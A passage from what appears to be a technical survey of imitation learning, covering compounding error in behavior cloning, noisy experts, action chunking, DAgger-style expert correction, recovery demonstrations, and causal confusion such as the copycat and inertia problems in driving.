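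Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that errors compound only to a limited extent under plain cloning if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. The flat curves for Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, show that the worst case need not be typical. The worst-case result does not carry over to language models that choose among a finite set of tokens.

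### Experts who slip

So far the aim has been to perform as well as the expert who made the recordings. Often the user wants to do better, because the expert occasionally makes mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this with a clean expert whose action is replaced, with probability η at each step, by one drawn from a noise distribution. The learner trains on recordings of this noisy expert but has to match the clean one.

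For a deterministic clean expert, they prove that a suitable form of cloning satisfies

$$D^2(\text{clean expert},\text{learner}) \;\lesssim\; (1+\eta)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Without noise, this matches the guarantee of Foster and colleagues up to a constant. With 2% noise, the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2) is 7.9 for a 100-step task and about 25,400 for a 500-step task. The learner would need that many times as many recordings for the same guarantee.

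Long recordings without a slip are rare. With a 2% chance of a slip at each step, 13% of recordings have none after 100 steps, but only about one in 24,000 has none after 500. If the task never returns to its usual course after a slip, only the recordings without one show what the expert does late in the task.

Sriraman and colleagues also prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that uses only recordings, even if the learner knows the noise rate η and the noise distribution. Their lower bound has an extra factor of η, so at 2% noise it is roughly fifty times smaller than the upper bound, ignoring unstated constants. The lower bound is weak at 100 steps, and the argument against cloning is much stronger for tasks of many hundreds of steps.

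Letting the learner question the noisy expert changes how the number of practice runs it needs grows with the horizon. The learner can drive cleanly to step 400 and ask there, and the answer is wrong only 2% of the time. In general, the number of runs then grows polynomially, at most with the square of the horizon in the paper's main algorithm. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is spread thinly over many actions, the number of runs doesn't depend on the horizon, even if the learner doesn't know the noise. At 2% noise, the slips then multiply the number of runs by about 1.04.

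The paper's first experiment is designed to be close to this worst case. A small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running sum. The noisy expert makes an error with probability 0.2 per step, and after its first visible error, everything it writes is random. Only about 0.3% of its recordings are free of errors. Cloning learned faster than any other method from a clean expert, but learned nothing useful from the noisy one. Standard on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores the learner's own attempts, also failed with the noisy expert, so not every kind of interaction is enough. Only a variant by Sriraman and colleagues reached perfect accuracy. It has the learner always write its most probable token while practicing, which keeps the learner's own random errors from leading it into states where the expert's answers are useless.

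When Sriraman and colleagues varied the noise and the number of terms, the learner sometimes learned faster from slightly noisy recordings than from clean ones. They suggest that the noise exposed it to states off the usual path, as a sloppier driver would have done for ALVINN.

In the second experiment, a language model with 270 million parameters learned to solve school mathematics problems from a model with one billion. With ordinary sampling, the teacher solved 60% of the test problems, and all the interactive methods did much better than cloning. The learner probably could not represent the teacher, so the advantage may come from that mismatch rather than noise. For the noisy case, the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, until the teacher solved none of the problems and often wrote gibberish. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation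 failed again, and only the new method improved on the untrained learner's 9%. The noise was so extreme that this result is weak evidence about a teacher that makes an occasional error.

### Action chunking as a test

Most robots trained by cloning today use action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot executes some or all of them before taking another. A popular explanation for why chunking works is that it shortens the horizon, since a 200-step task executed in chunks of ten requires only 20 decisions. If that were right, the success of chunking would be evidence that the number of decisions is what harms cloned policies.

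Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, offer a different explanation based on stability. They prove that long enough chunks prevent exponential compounding if the system is stable when nobody reacts to it. On the sloping road, suppose the learner that steers the wrong way plans two steps at a time. Its first correction still takes the van to 1.1 times its original offset. But the learner planned the second correction as if the first would bring the van almost to the middle, so the second is tiny, and the slope brings the van back to about half its original offset. If the learner had checked the van's position at every step, the offset would have grown to 1.21 times its original size. For systems that are not stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues prove that it helps to add random noise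 to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, which provides examples from just off the expert's path.

Two studies from August 2026 tested the explanations on robot tasks. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose one action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so it does not shorten the horizon. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, delayed policies did as well as chunking or better. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunking reduces compounding error because it acts on older observations, not because it makes fewer decisions. They also found that the human's action was easiest to predict from the camera image from ten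 steps earlier, which suggests that people do not respond only to the present image.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that this last point matters most. In their simulated tasks, learners that saw only two recent frames benefited from acting for long stretches without new observations if the expert had relied on memory. If the expert acted on the current state alone, observing at every step was usually best. On a furniture assembly task, whether the expert relied on memory mattered much more than measures against compounding error. Learners that saw enough past frames gained nothing from acting without new observations.

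This conflicts with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which chunking helped even though the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the learner may have had too little data, or that chunking helped because of how the training data was selected. The expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and the learner was trained only on its successes. Among successful attempts, an action can depend on the past even if the expert's choices never did. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but the success of chunking is weak evidence about the horizon.

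### Growth of error by condition

The table gives worst-case bounds, except where it reports a measurement. "Fixed total reward" means that R does not depend on the horizon.

| Condition | Growth with the horizon H | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert that the learner can represent, shared parameters, fixed total reward | None | Foster and colleagues |
| The same, with up to 1 in reward per step | Linear | Foster and colleagues |
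| The same, with a separate policy for each step | Quadratic | Rajaraman and colleagues; Foster and colleagues |
| Random expert, shared parameters, up to 1 in reward per step | Loss linear, but recordings needed grow quadratically | Foster and colleagues |
| Learner that disagrees with the expert on a fixed share of steps, whatever the data | Linear with fixed total reward, quadratic with up to 1 per step | Foster and colleagues |
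| Learner that sees only images, expert that has the exact state | Strong growth, as measured in simulation | *To Distill or Decide?* |
| Continuous actions, unknown stable system, simple policy | Exponential, up to a cap | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, stable system, long enough chunks | No exponential growth | Zhang and colleagues |
| Noisy expert, recordings only, clean expert as the target | Recordings needed grow exponentially | Sriraman and colleagues |
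| Noisy expert, questions during practice | Practice runs needed grow polynomially, or not at all under stronger assumptions | Sriraman and colleagues |

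## Asking the expert to correct the learner's own states

A careful expert rarely makes the mistakes a learner will make, so recordings of the expert rarely show how to recover from them. The most direct remedy is to let the learner act, see where it ends up, and ask the expert what to do there. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) does this systematically.

### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds. Ross and colleagues define it as follows:

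1. In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the recordings. This is ordinary cloning.
2. In each later round i, the expert and the current learner share control. At every step, the expert's action takes effect with probability β_i, and otherwise the learner's does.
3. The expert gives the right action for every state along the way, including the states where the learner was in control.
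4. These new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new learner trains on the whole collection.
5. After N rounds, the engineer tests the learners from all rounds and keeps the best.

Sharing control helps at the start, when a poor learner acting alone would spend its runs in places that a better one will never visit. A common choice is to halve the expert's share of the steps each round, from all of them to a half, then a quarter. The share has to shrink toward zero because the final learner will act alone. Even a small share can affect many runs when the task is long. If the expert has a 1% chance of taking each step in a 100-step task, it acts at least once in 63% of the runs. The simplest version of DAgger gives the learner full control from the second round on.

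### What "no regret" guarantees

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the learner commits to a policy, then receives a batch of states and is scored by its error on them. Regret is the learner's average error over all rounds, minus the average error of the single policy that would have done best on the same batches. If the learner averaged 3% error and the best fixed policy would have averaged 2%, the regret is one percentage point. A method has no regret if its regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

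This definition suits imitation because it doesn't restrict where the states come from. They may even depend on the policy the learner has just chosen, which is what makes ordinary supervised learning fail. Retraining on all the data so far has no regret if the error measure is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

Write ε_N for the error of the best fixed policy on all the batches and γ_N for the regret after N rounds. Without shared control, the bound follows in three steps:

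1. Each learner's error in its own round is its error on states that it reached itself. Averaged over the rounds, this error is at most ε_N + γ_N.
2. At least one learner does no worse than the average, so its error on its own states, ε′, is at most ε_N + γ_N.
3. By the handover argument from the section on compounding, this learner's extra cost in a μ-recoverable task is at most μHε′.

Together these give

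$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \mu H\,(\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N)$$

With μ = 5, a horizon of 1,000 and ε_N = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 5 once the regret is negligible, compared with a quadratic bound of 1,000 for cloning at the same error rate. Under the convexity assumption, γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N, so reducing the regret term to a constant takes on the order of μH rounds. That is thousands of rounds in this example, whereas the experiments below used about 20.

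The bound is useful only when ε_N is small, and nobody can choose ε_N in advance. It measures how badly the best available policy copies the expert across all the states the learners reached, and that error may be large. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) accordingly cautions that the bound doesn't guarantee performance with finite data. The bound also doesn't show that asking the expert always beats cloning. In some tasks asking can't do better, as the snowy drives in the previous section illustrated.

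Regret also compares policies on the states that the learners visited, rather than on the states each policy would visit by itself. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) uses this gap to construct a task where DAgger can get stuck. The learner makes three choices and must follow one of two rules, "always left" or "always right". The expert goes left three times, unless chance sends it right at the first junction, in which case it goes right twice more. "Always left" is the better rule. But suppose a few unlucky recordings start the learner on "always right". On each of the learner's runs, the expert then answers left, right, right. Two of the three answers support the learner's current rule, so it keeps that rule forever and has no regret. More recordings of the expert alone would have corrected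 the learner, because most of those show left turns.

### Karts, Mario and a test with equal labels

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering. The learner was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, and each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were much alike and showed no recoveries. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. An earlier method called SMILe, which adds a new policy to a random mixture each round, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the mixture sometimes runs a poor policy.

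In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly. The learner again used simple linear rules, one for each of four buttons. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's learner covered an average of 2,980 units when it had full control from the second round, and 3,030 units when the expert's share of control halved each round. When that share fell by only a tenth per round, the learner was still improving after 20 rounds.

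The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so no recording showed what to do right next to one. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck in early rounds, but the learner then learned from the planner's answers to jump free. The expert's share of control may also have helped by getting Mario moving again, so that the data contained more than repeated views of the same obstacle.

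The gain was much smaller in a third test, on reading handwritten words letter by letter. Cloning got 83.6% of the letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. The learner's guesses affected only one part of its input, the previous letter, and did not change the image of the next letter.

DAgger also collects more labels than the initial cloning, but *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) shows that the extra data doesn't fully explain its advantage in one robot task. With 26,373 labels on the teacher's own runs, the learner succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels and amount of training, but on states the learner had visited, it succeeded in 87.8%. Cloning with 111,555 labels, more than four times as many, reached only 78.8%, compared with 90.7% for DAgger. The first round of corrections brought most of the gain.

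How much corrections help also depends on the learner. In 100 random grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger clearly outperformed cloning when the learner was a linear classifier that couldn't represent the expert. With deep decision trees, which could represent the expert, cloning and DAgger improved at the same rate. The learners in both games above were linear, so those results probably show DAgger at its best.

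Expert corrections can also make a weak learner worse. In another simulation by the same group, a point-like robot became four times as heavy in a region that the expert never entered. The learner trained with DAgger strayed into that region and then could not fit one linear rule to both regions. The cloned learner was trained only on data from the region the expert visited, and it matched the expert.

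### Counting what a mistake costs

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Suppose a learner drives off a cliff at one step of a 1,000-step drive, and afterward both the learner and the expert would go straight. The learner disagrees with the expert on only 0.1% of the steps. Another learner that wobbles on 1% of the steps but arrives safely is ten times worse by DAgger's measure. The recoverability constant μ is huge here, so the bound is still correct but too loose to be useful.

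*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) proposes AggreVaTe, which measures the cost of actions instead. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries an action. The expert then finishes the drive, and the computer records the total cost from that moment on. The next learner trains on all such examples to choose low-cost actions. Going over the cliff now has a high cost because even the expert can't finish well from there, while a wobble adds almost no cost.

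The guarantee has the same form as DAgger's, but μ disappears because the error is already in units of cost. The extra cost over the whole task is at most H times the average amount by which the learner's actions cost more than the best ones, plus terms that vanish with more rounds. But each run gives only the cost of one action in one state, whereas a run of DAgger gives the correct action at every step.

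AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert can do things the learner cannot. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road safely, so the recorded costs favor it. If no policy the learner can represent can stay on that road, the learner will still choose it and eventually fall, even though it could have driven the safe road.

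### What it is like to be the expert

A planning program can supply any number of corrections. DAgger is much harder for a human expert, who gets tired and has to steer even though the steering has no effect.

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, ran into this when they trained a small drone to fly between trees using one camera. In the later rounds, the drone flew itself while the pilot moved a joystick that only recorded the answers. The researchers report three problems and a fix for each:

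- The pilot couldn't see the drone respond and tended to turn too hard. A line on the screen now showed roughly where the current command would have taken the drone.
- The pilot reacted late when the drone did something unexpected. The researchers let the pilot give the answers afterwards, on video at a third of normal speed.
- A poor learner would have crashed, so the pilot could take over or force a landing. DAgger's guarantee survives this if some policy can stay within the region the pilot considers safe.

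With these changes, the drone needed no rescues in an indoor test after three rounds. Outdoors, it avoided more than 680 trees over more than three kilometers.

Experts can give poor corrections even when the video is slowed down. In the study by Laskey and colleagues, ten people taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. They began with 20 demonstrations by game controller. They then gave 40 more in the same way or, for comparison, marked corrections on half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts. The robot succeeded about 60% of the time with demonstrations alone and about 40% with corrections. Five of the participants later tried to reproduce their own controller movements in the correction interface. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for the arm's extension. Poor corrections may not be the only cause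 of the lower success rate, because the robot's attempts had also led it into places that required complicated movements, such as backing up.

### Letting the person take over

Sharing control at random doesn't solve the problem either. Sometimes the person turns the wheel and nothing happens, which feels like a steering delay and tends to make people overcorrect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the person decide when to take control. In human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the person sees trouble, takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the steps under the person's control enter the training data. The person therefore feels the effect of each of their actions, but the data lacks the correct actions for the moments just before the takeover, when the mistake began.

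Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All methods started from the same cloned policy. In test driving, the clone left the road six times and hit one obstacle, ordinary DAgger left the road once and hit one obstacle, and human-gated DAgger did neither. The researchers say there was too little test driving for firm conclusions. They consider the human-gated method unsuitable wherever people can't recognize danger and react quickly.

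*TimelyDAgger* (2026) points out that a person who might have to take over also has to watch the robot all the time. Robot-gated methods let the robot decide when to ask for help. ThriftyDAgger, for example, asks when several copies of the policy choose different actions, which suggests an unfamiliar state, or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. The person can then do other work, but each request interrupts that work. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of switches between robot and person by 60% compared with an earlier robot-gated method, with no loss in performance.

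Robots still often ask for help when they don't need it. In real robot tests, *Reward-DAgger* (2026) found that ThriftyDAgger and another older method often asked for help during attempts that were going well. Its own rule, which tracks estimated progress on the task, rarely did. A person also judged whether the robot could still recover from the state in which it asked. If a request comes too late, the expert has nothing useful to demonstrate.

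A person operating a robot arm remotely can be clumsy even with full control. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore blends the person's command with the robot's instead of letting the person take over completely. The person's command gets more weight when they push harder, when the two commands point in different directions, and when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. On two real tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds, the trained robot succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often than with human-gated DAgger. Two of the authors supplied the corrections for those tests. Both methods brought smaller gains with data from 14 novices, so results from practiced demonstrators may overstate what ordinary users would achieve.

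Better correction methods also can't remove a fault that the corrections share with the original demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of human-gated DAgger on their furniture task, with 40 corrections per round. The corrections fixed slips such as missed insertions. But when the expert acted partly from memory, the robot kept idling or realigning the same part, because it still couldn't tell from two frames when to move on.

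### Disturbing the expert instead

All these methods let a half-trained learner act, which can be dangerous. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) keeps the expert in charge and disturbs the controls instead. In the van, a computer would add small random jolts to the steering while the driver drives. The driver would correct each one, and the computer would record the driver's intended steering without the jolts. This solves Pomerleau's problem with deliberate swerving, because the learner trains on the driver's corrections but never on the jolts that made them necessary.

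The noise added to the expert's actions should resemble the learner's own errors. DART first trains a learner on some demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the expert's on others. It then matches the size and direction of the noise to those differences, scaled by a guess of how large the final learner's errors will be. If the learner tends to misjudge steering but not speed, most of the noise goes into the steering. Untuned random noise did badly in the simulations.

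On four simulated walking and running bodies, DART did as well as DAgger. On the humanoid, the expert earned only 5% less reward than usual while collecting data under DART's noise, whereas DAgger's learners earned over 80% less during their practice. Four people also taught a real robot to reach a bottle behind other objects, with 40 demonstrations for each method. The robot succeeded 49% of the time after plain cloning and 79% after DART. Doubling the noise lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because that much noise was too hard for people to handle.

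Laskey and colleagues note that noise does not help if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Noise can also hurt if it ends up in the recorded answers. In the work of Sriraman and colleagues, a noisy expert made cloning exponentially harder, partly because the recordings included the expert's wrong actions.

| Cost for the expert | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
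| Giving answers without feeling their effect | Human-gated takeover, DART | Takeovers miss the start of a mistake |
| Reacting late | Slow replay, DART | Replay takes extra time, and its answers can still be poor |
| Watching all the time | Robot-gated requests | False alarms, interruptions and late requests |
| Danger while a poor learner acts | DART, takeover, a larger share of control for the expert | Strong noise is itself hard to handle |
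| States with no good action left | Early takeover; AggreVaTe teaches the learner to avoid them | AggreVaTe has to reach such states to learn their cost |

### Recovery demonstrations collected in advance

DART suggests that the learner may not have to act during data collection, as long as the expert demonstrates the right repairs. One could also set up the mistakes by hand. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four tabletop tasks with real robots: inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping up trash, placing a disk in a groove and stacking cubes.

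Recovery demonstrations begin after a failure and show the repair. In some, a person operated the robot remotely. In others, people wearing cameras made the repairs with their own hands. An operator could collect about 49 recoveries per hour with the robot but more than 500 by hand, mainly because setting up and resetting a failure takes so long with a robot. Each task started with 50 ordinary robot demonstrations, and the table shows the average success rate after adding other data.

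| Added to 50 ordinary robot demonstrations | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 ordinary human demonstrations | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 ordinary human demonstrations | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
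| The same data with EgoRecovery's added design | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Ordinary demonstrations alone never taught the robot to recover, even with 300 more of them. After fifty demonstrations of recovery on the robot were added, it succeeded more than half the time when starting from a failed state. Recovery demonstrations by a human hand were of little use without the robot ones, because they show what needs repairing but not which robot movements will repair it.

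In the added design, the network predicts four numbers that describe how much correcting movement remains, a quantity that means about the same thing for a hand and a gripper. It also estimates whether the robot needs to recover, and the four numbers affect its actions in proportion to that estimate. With this influence always fully on, success from a normal start fell from 80% to 70%.

Each percentage comes from 80 attempts, and some of the differences are less certain than others. The 95% confidence intervals for 71.2% and 85.0% overlap, at about 61–80% and 76–91%. Replacing 300 ordinary human demonstrations with 300 human recoveries added only about six points, or five more successes out of 80. But the step from zero to 52.5% is far too large to be chance. Collection effort doesn't explain the final result, because putting the same effort into collecting 80 robot recoveries alone gave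 60.0%.

Ge and colleagues started their tests from the same kinds of failure they had staged for training, but from different positions. The results therefore show that a robot can learn to repair failures people anticipated, but not how often its own mistakes would be of those kinds. Recovery demonstrations keep the ratio C from the section on compounding small only if they cover the states the learner strays into.

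For a dropped cube or a half-inserted brush, people can list the likely failures before training anything, and staging them may well replace interaction. Mario's failure was harder to predict because the planner never stood right next to an obstacle, so someone watching it play would have had little reason to stage that state. After watching the clone for a few minutes, though, anyone could have staged it. A short look at the learner's own attempts may therefore be enough to decide which repairs to demonstrate. The object-retrieval experiment also suggests this, since its first round of corrections produced about 20 of the 24 percentage points that DAgger gained over three rounds.

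## Causal confusion: learning the wrong reason for an action

Recovery demonstrations help a learner that doesn't know what to do in an unfamiliar state. A learner can also fail in a state that the expert recorded hundreds of times, because it has learned the wrong reason for the expert's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

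Suppose the driver stops once a minute, the camera takes ten images a second, and the light goes on and off one image later than the brake. The rule "brake whenever the light is on" is wrong in two images out of 600, which makes it 99.7% accurate. A car that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

### Causes and nuisance variables

We can write the state as a list of variables X₁, …, Xₙ. The variables that the expert's action depends on, such as the pedestrian ahead, are its causes, and the rest are nuisance variables. A nuisance variable such as the brake light can still predict the action very well, because earlier states and actions affect every variable in the current state. Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy fails because it treats a nuisance variable as a cause.

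Setting a variable by hand can reveal the difference between the expert and the confused learner. For example, switching on the brake light by hand doesn't affect the expert's braking, but it makes the confused learner brake. Statisticians write p(a | do(x)) for the probability of action a when someone forces the state to be x, regardless of what led up to it. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that responds to every such intervention as the expert would must have identified the right causes.

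As with compounding error, testing on held-out recordings can't reveal the fault, because the light predicts the expert's braking just as well in those recordings. Once the learner drives, its own braking controls the light, so the light no longer indicates whether a pedestrian is ahead.

Compounding error begins with a slip, but a causally confused learner has the wrong rule from the start, so it can fail without leaving the expert's path. More recordings of the same kind only add stops in which the light and the brake go together, so the wrong rule still scores 99.7%. To tell the two problems apart, one can change only the suspected nuisance variable in a recorded image and see whether the learner's action changes.

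This definition assumes that the learner can also see the true causes. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats causes that the learner can't see as a separate problem, which the next section covers.

### More input, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill), Hopper (moving a simulated one-legged body forward) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They gave one learner a nuisance variable, the expert's previous action, as an extra input. In the Atari games, this was a small number drawn on the screen. The other learner received random noise in its place or, in the Atari games, the unaltered image. Both learners had the same architecture and the same demonstrations.

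Both learners reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The reward of the learner that didn't receive the previous action as input approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. The learner that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, it had lower held-out error than the other learner but still earned less reward.

The nuisance variable was artificial here, but de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment compared a learner that was given the car's past positions with one that was not.

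| | Held-out error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without history | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The learner with history predicted the expert's actions better and drove worse on every measure, although the number of collisions varied a lot. Past positions are useful because they show the car's speed, but they also show what the driver has just been doing.

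### Testing candidate causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out which one works. With n variables there are 2ⁿ sets, so training a separate network for each is out of the question. They train a single network instead. For each training example, they draw a random set of variables, blank out all the others and tell the network which ones they blanked. If G is a list of ones and zeros that marks the variables in the set, the policy is

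$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G])$$

where X ⊙ G is the state with the other variables set to zero. In MountainCar, the variables are the car's position, its speed and the previous action, so the network contains eight policies. Some of them use the previous action and some don't.

The second step is to choose among these policies, in one of two ways. The learner can act with various policies and collect the states in which they disagree most. The expert then says what to do in those states, and the policies that agree with the expert score highest. This uses the expert's corrections much as DAgger does, but it needs fewer corrections because it uses them only to choose between existing policies. The other way is to let the policies perform the task and compare their total rewards. This requires no expert, but unlike plain cloning, it requires a way to score an attempt.

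Thirty variables form about a billion possible sets, too many to test one by one. The method therefore gives each variable a weight, estimates the weights by linear regression on the attempts so far, and tries promising sets more often.

In MountainCar and Hopper, comparing rewards identified the true causes, and after tens of attempts the learner performed nearly as well as the one without the nuisance variable. Asking the expert for a small number of answers also improved on the confused learner and beat DAgger, which needed hundreds of answers to do as well in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Comparing rewards helped in all three Atari games, but asking the expert did not work. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the score.

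The method also needs variables that are already separate. An image has no "brake light" variable, so another network must first compress the image into a short list of numbers, each ideally describing one thing. Deliberately mixing the three MountainCar variables lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when the researchers chose by reward and from −140 to −165 when they chose by expert answers.

A common method for finding the causes of an expert's actions from recordings alone can fail. It checks whether a variable still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information by this test, and the nuisance variable added 0.027. The method fails because the car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they should add no further information.

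### The copycat problem

In all five tasks, the nuisance variable was the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that this is the most common form of causal confusion, and call it the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous one from its input. Two successive camera images can be enough, because they show whether the car is speeding up.

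Suppose a driver only brakes or accelerates, and repeats the last action 95% of the time. A learner that always copies the last action is 95% accurate on any recording of this driver. When the learner drives and has stopped at a red light, its own last action is "brake", so it brakes again and never starts. Its agreement with the expert drops from 95% to zero as soon as the light turns green. A second learner responds only to the traffic light but misreads it in 6% of the images. It is 94% accurate, so it scores below the first learner on held-out recordings, yet it moves off almost at once when the light changes.

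A copier that chooses its actions at random with the right frequencies doesn't solve the problem either. It switches with probability 5% at each step, so it starts moving after 20 steps on average, whether the light is green or red.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying of previous actions in six simulated bodies. They hid the velocities, so a learner needed two successive observations to infer them, and measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the cloned learner's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error was about a fifth of the expert's for Walker2d and less than a thirtieth for a humanoid. This isn't proof of copying, because a learner that just smoothed out randomness in the expert's actions would also be easier to predict. But the learners with the most predictable actions tended to receive the least reward,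 and some learners controlling HalfCheetah, a running body, never started to move.

Their remedy removes the information that makes copying possible. The first part of the policy network turns the observations into a short code, and the second part chooses the action from the code. An additional network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from the code, and the first part is trained to prevent this. When actions change slowly, removing everything about the previous action would also remove most of the information needed to predict the next one. The adversary therefore receives the next action as well. Removing what the two actions have in common then no longer hinders the adversary, so the first part learns to remove only the information specific to the previous action. The method also adds noise to the code, which pushes the network to leave out unnecessary details.

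| Average reward | One observation | Two observations | Two observations with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The second observation helped in five of the six tasks even without the remedy, so history doesn't always hurt. With the remedy, it helped much more in several of them. In Hopper, the adversary without the added noise raised the reward from 293 to 683, but it also made the learner's error in predicting the expert's next action about ten times as large, so choosing by held-out error would have selected the policy with the lower reward.

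DAgger with 1,000 expert answers did even better in most tasks, reaching 2,170 in Walker2d. De Haan and colleagues' method reached only 474 there, less than plain cloning with two observations, probably because it couldn't separate the variables. Wen and colleagues report that their own method didn't significantly improve performance when the learner worked from images, as a car usually does.

### Cars that stay stopped

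Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure in a realistic driving simulator. Their learner received one camera image, the car's current speed and a direction for the next junction. It had no history, but the current speed was enough to mislead it. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary at the next step, so the learner came to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and they counted an attempt as a case of it if the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

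The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. The increase was clearest in an empty town that the learner had never seen, in new weather. With 10 hours of recordings, the learner reached its goal in 91% of attempts and ran out of time in 4%. With 100 hours, it reached the goal in only 55% and ran out of time in 42%, though not every timeout is a case of inertia. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the increase to a lack of variety, since extra hours of driving add many ordinary moments and few unusual ones.

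Success did not fall in every test. In the same town with familiar weather, it rose from 66% to 72% with the larger dataset. When the researchers trained the image network from scratch instead of starting with one that already recognized objects, more data slightly improved success overall, although inertia still became more common. More data can also hurt for reasons unrelated to inertia. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on smaller and larger datasets drawn from the same distribution, and the larger dataset gave slightly worse results in two tasks. The growing share of inertia failures is therefore better evidence for causal confusion than the fall in the success rate.

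Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages the network to use visual cues about the car's motion and rely less on the speed input. With 10 hours of recordings, the added task raised success in the empty new town with new weather from 66% to 90%, but some cars still failed to start.

A more recent benchmark keeps the recorded past the same and changes the car's destination. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) took 3,888 real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. They added new destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight, making about 9,100 combinations of scene and goal in total. A planner that only extends the car's previous motion should do much worse on the new goals. The imitation planner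 they tested completed 51% of the original drives but only 21% of the larger set.

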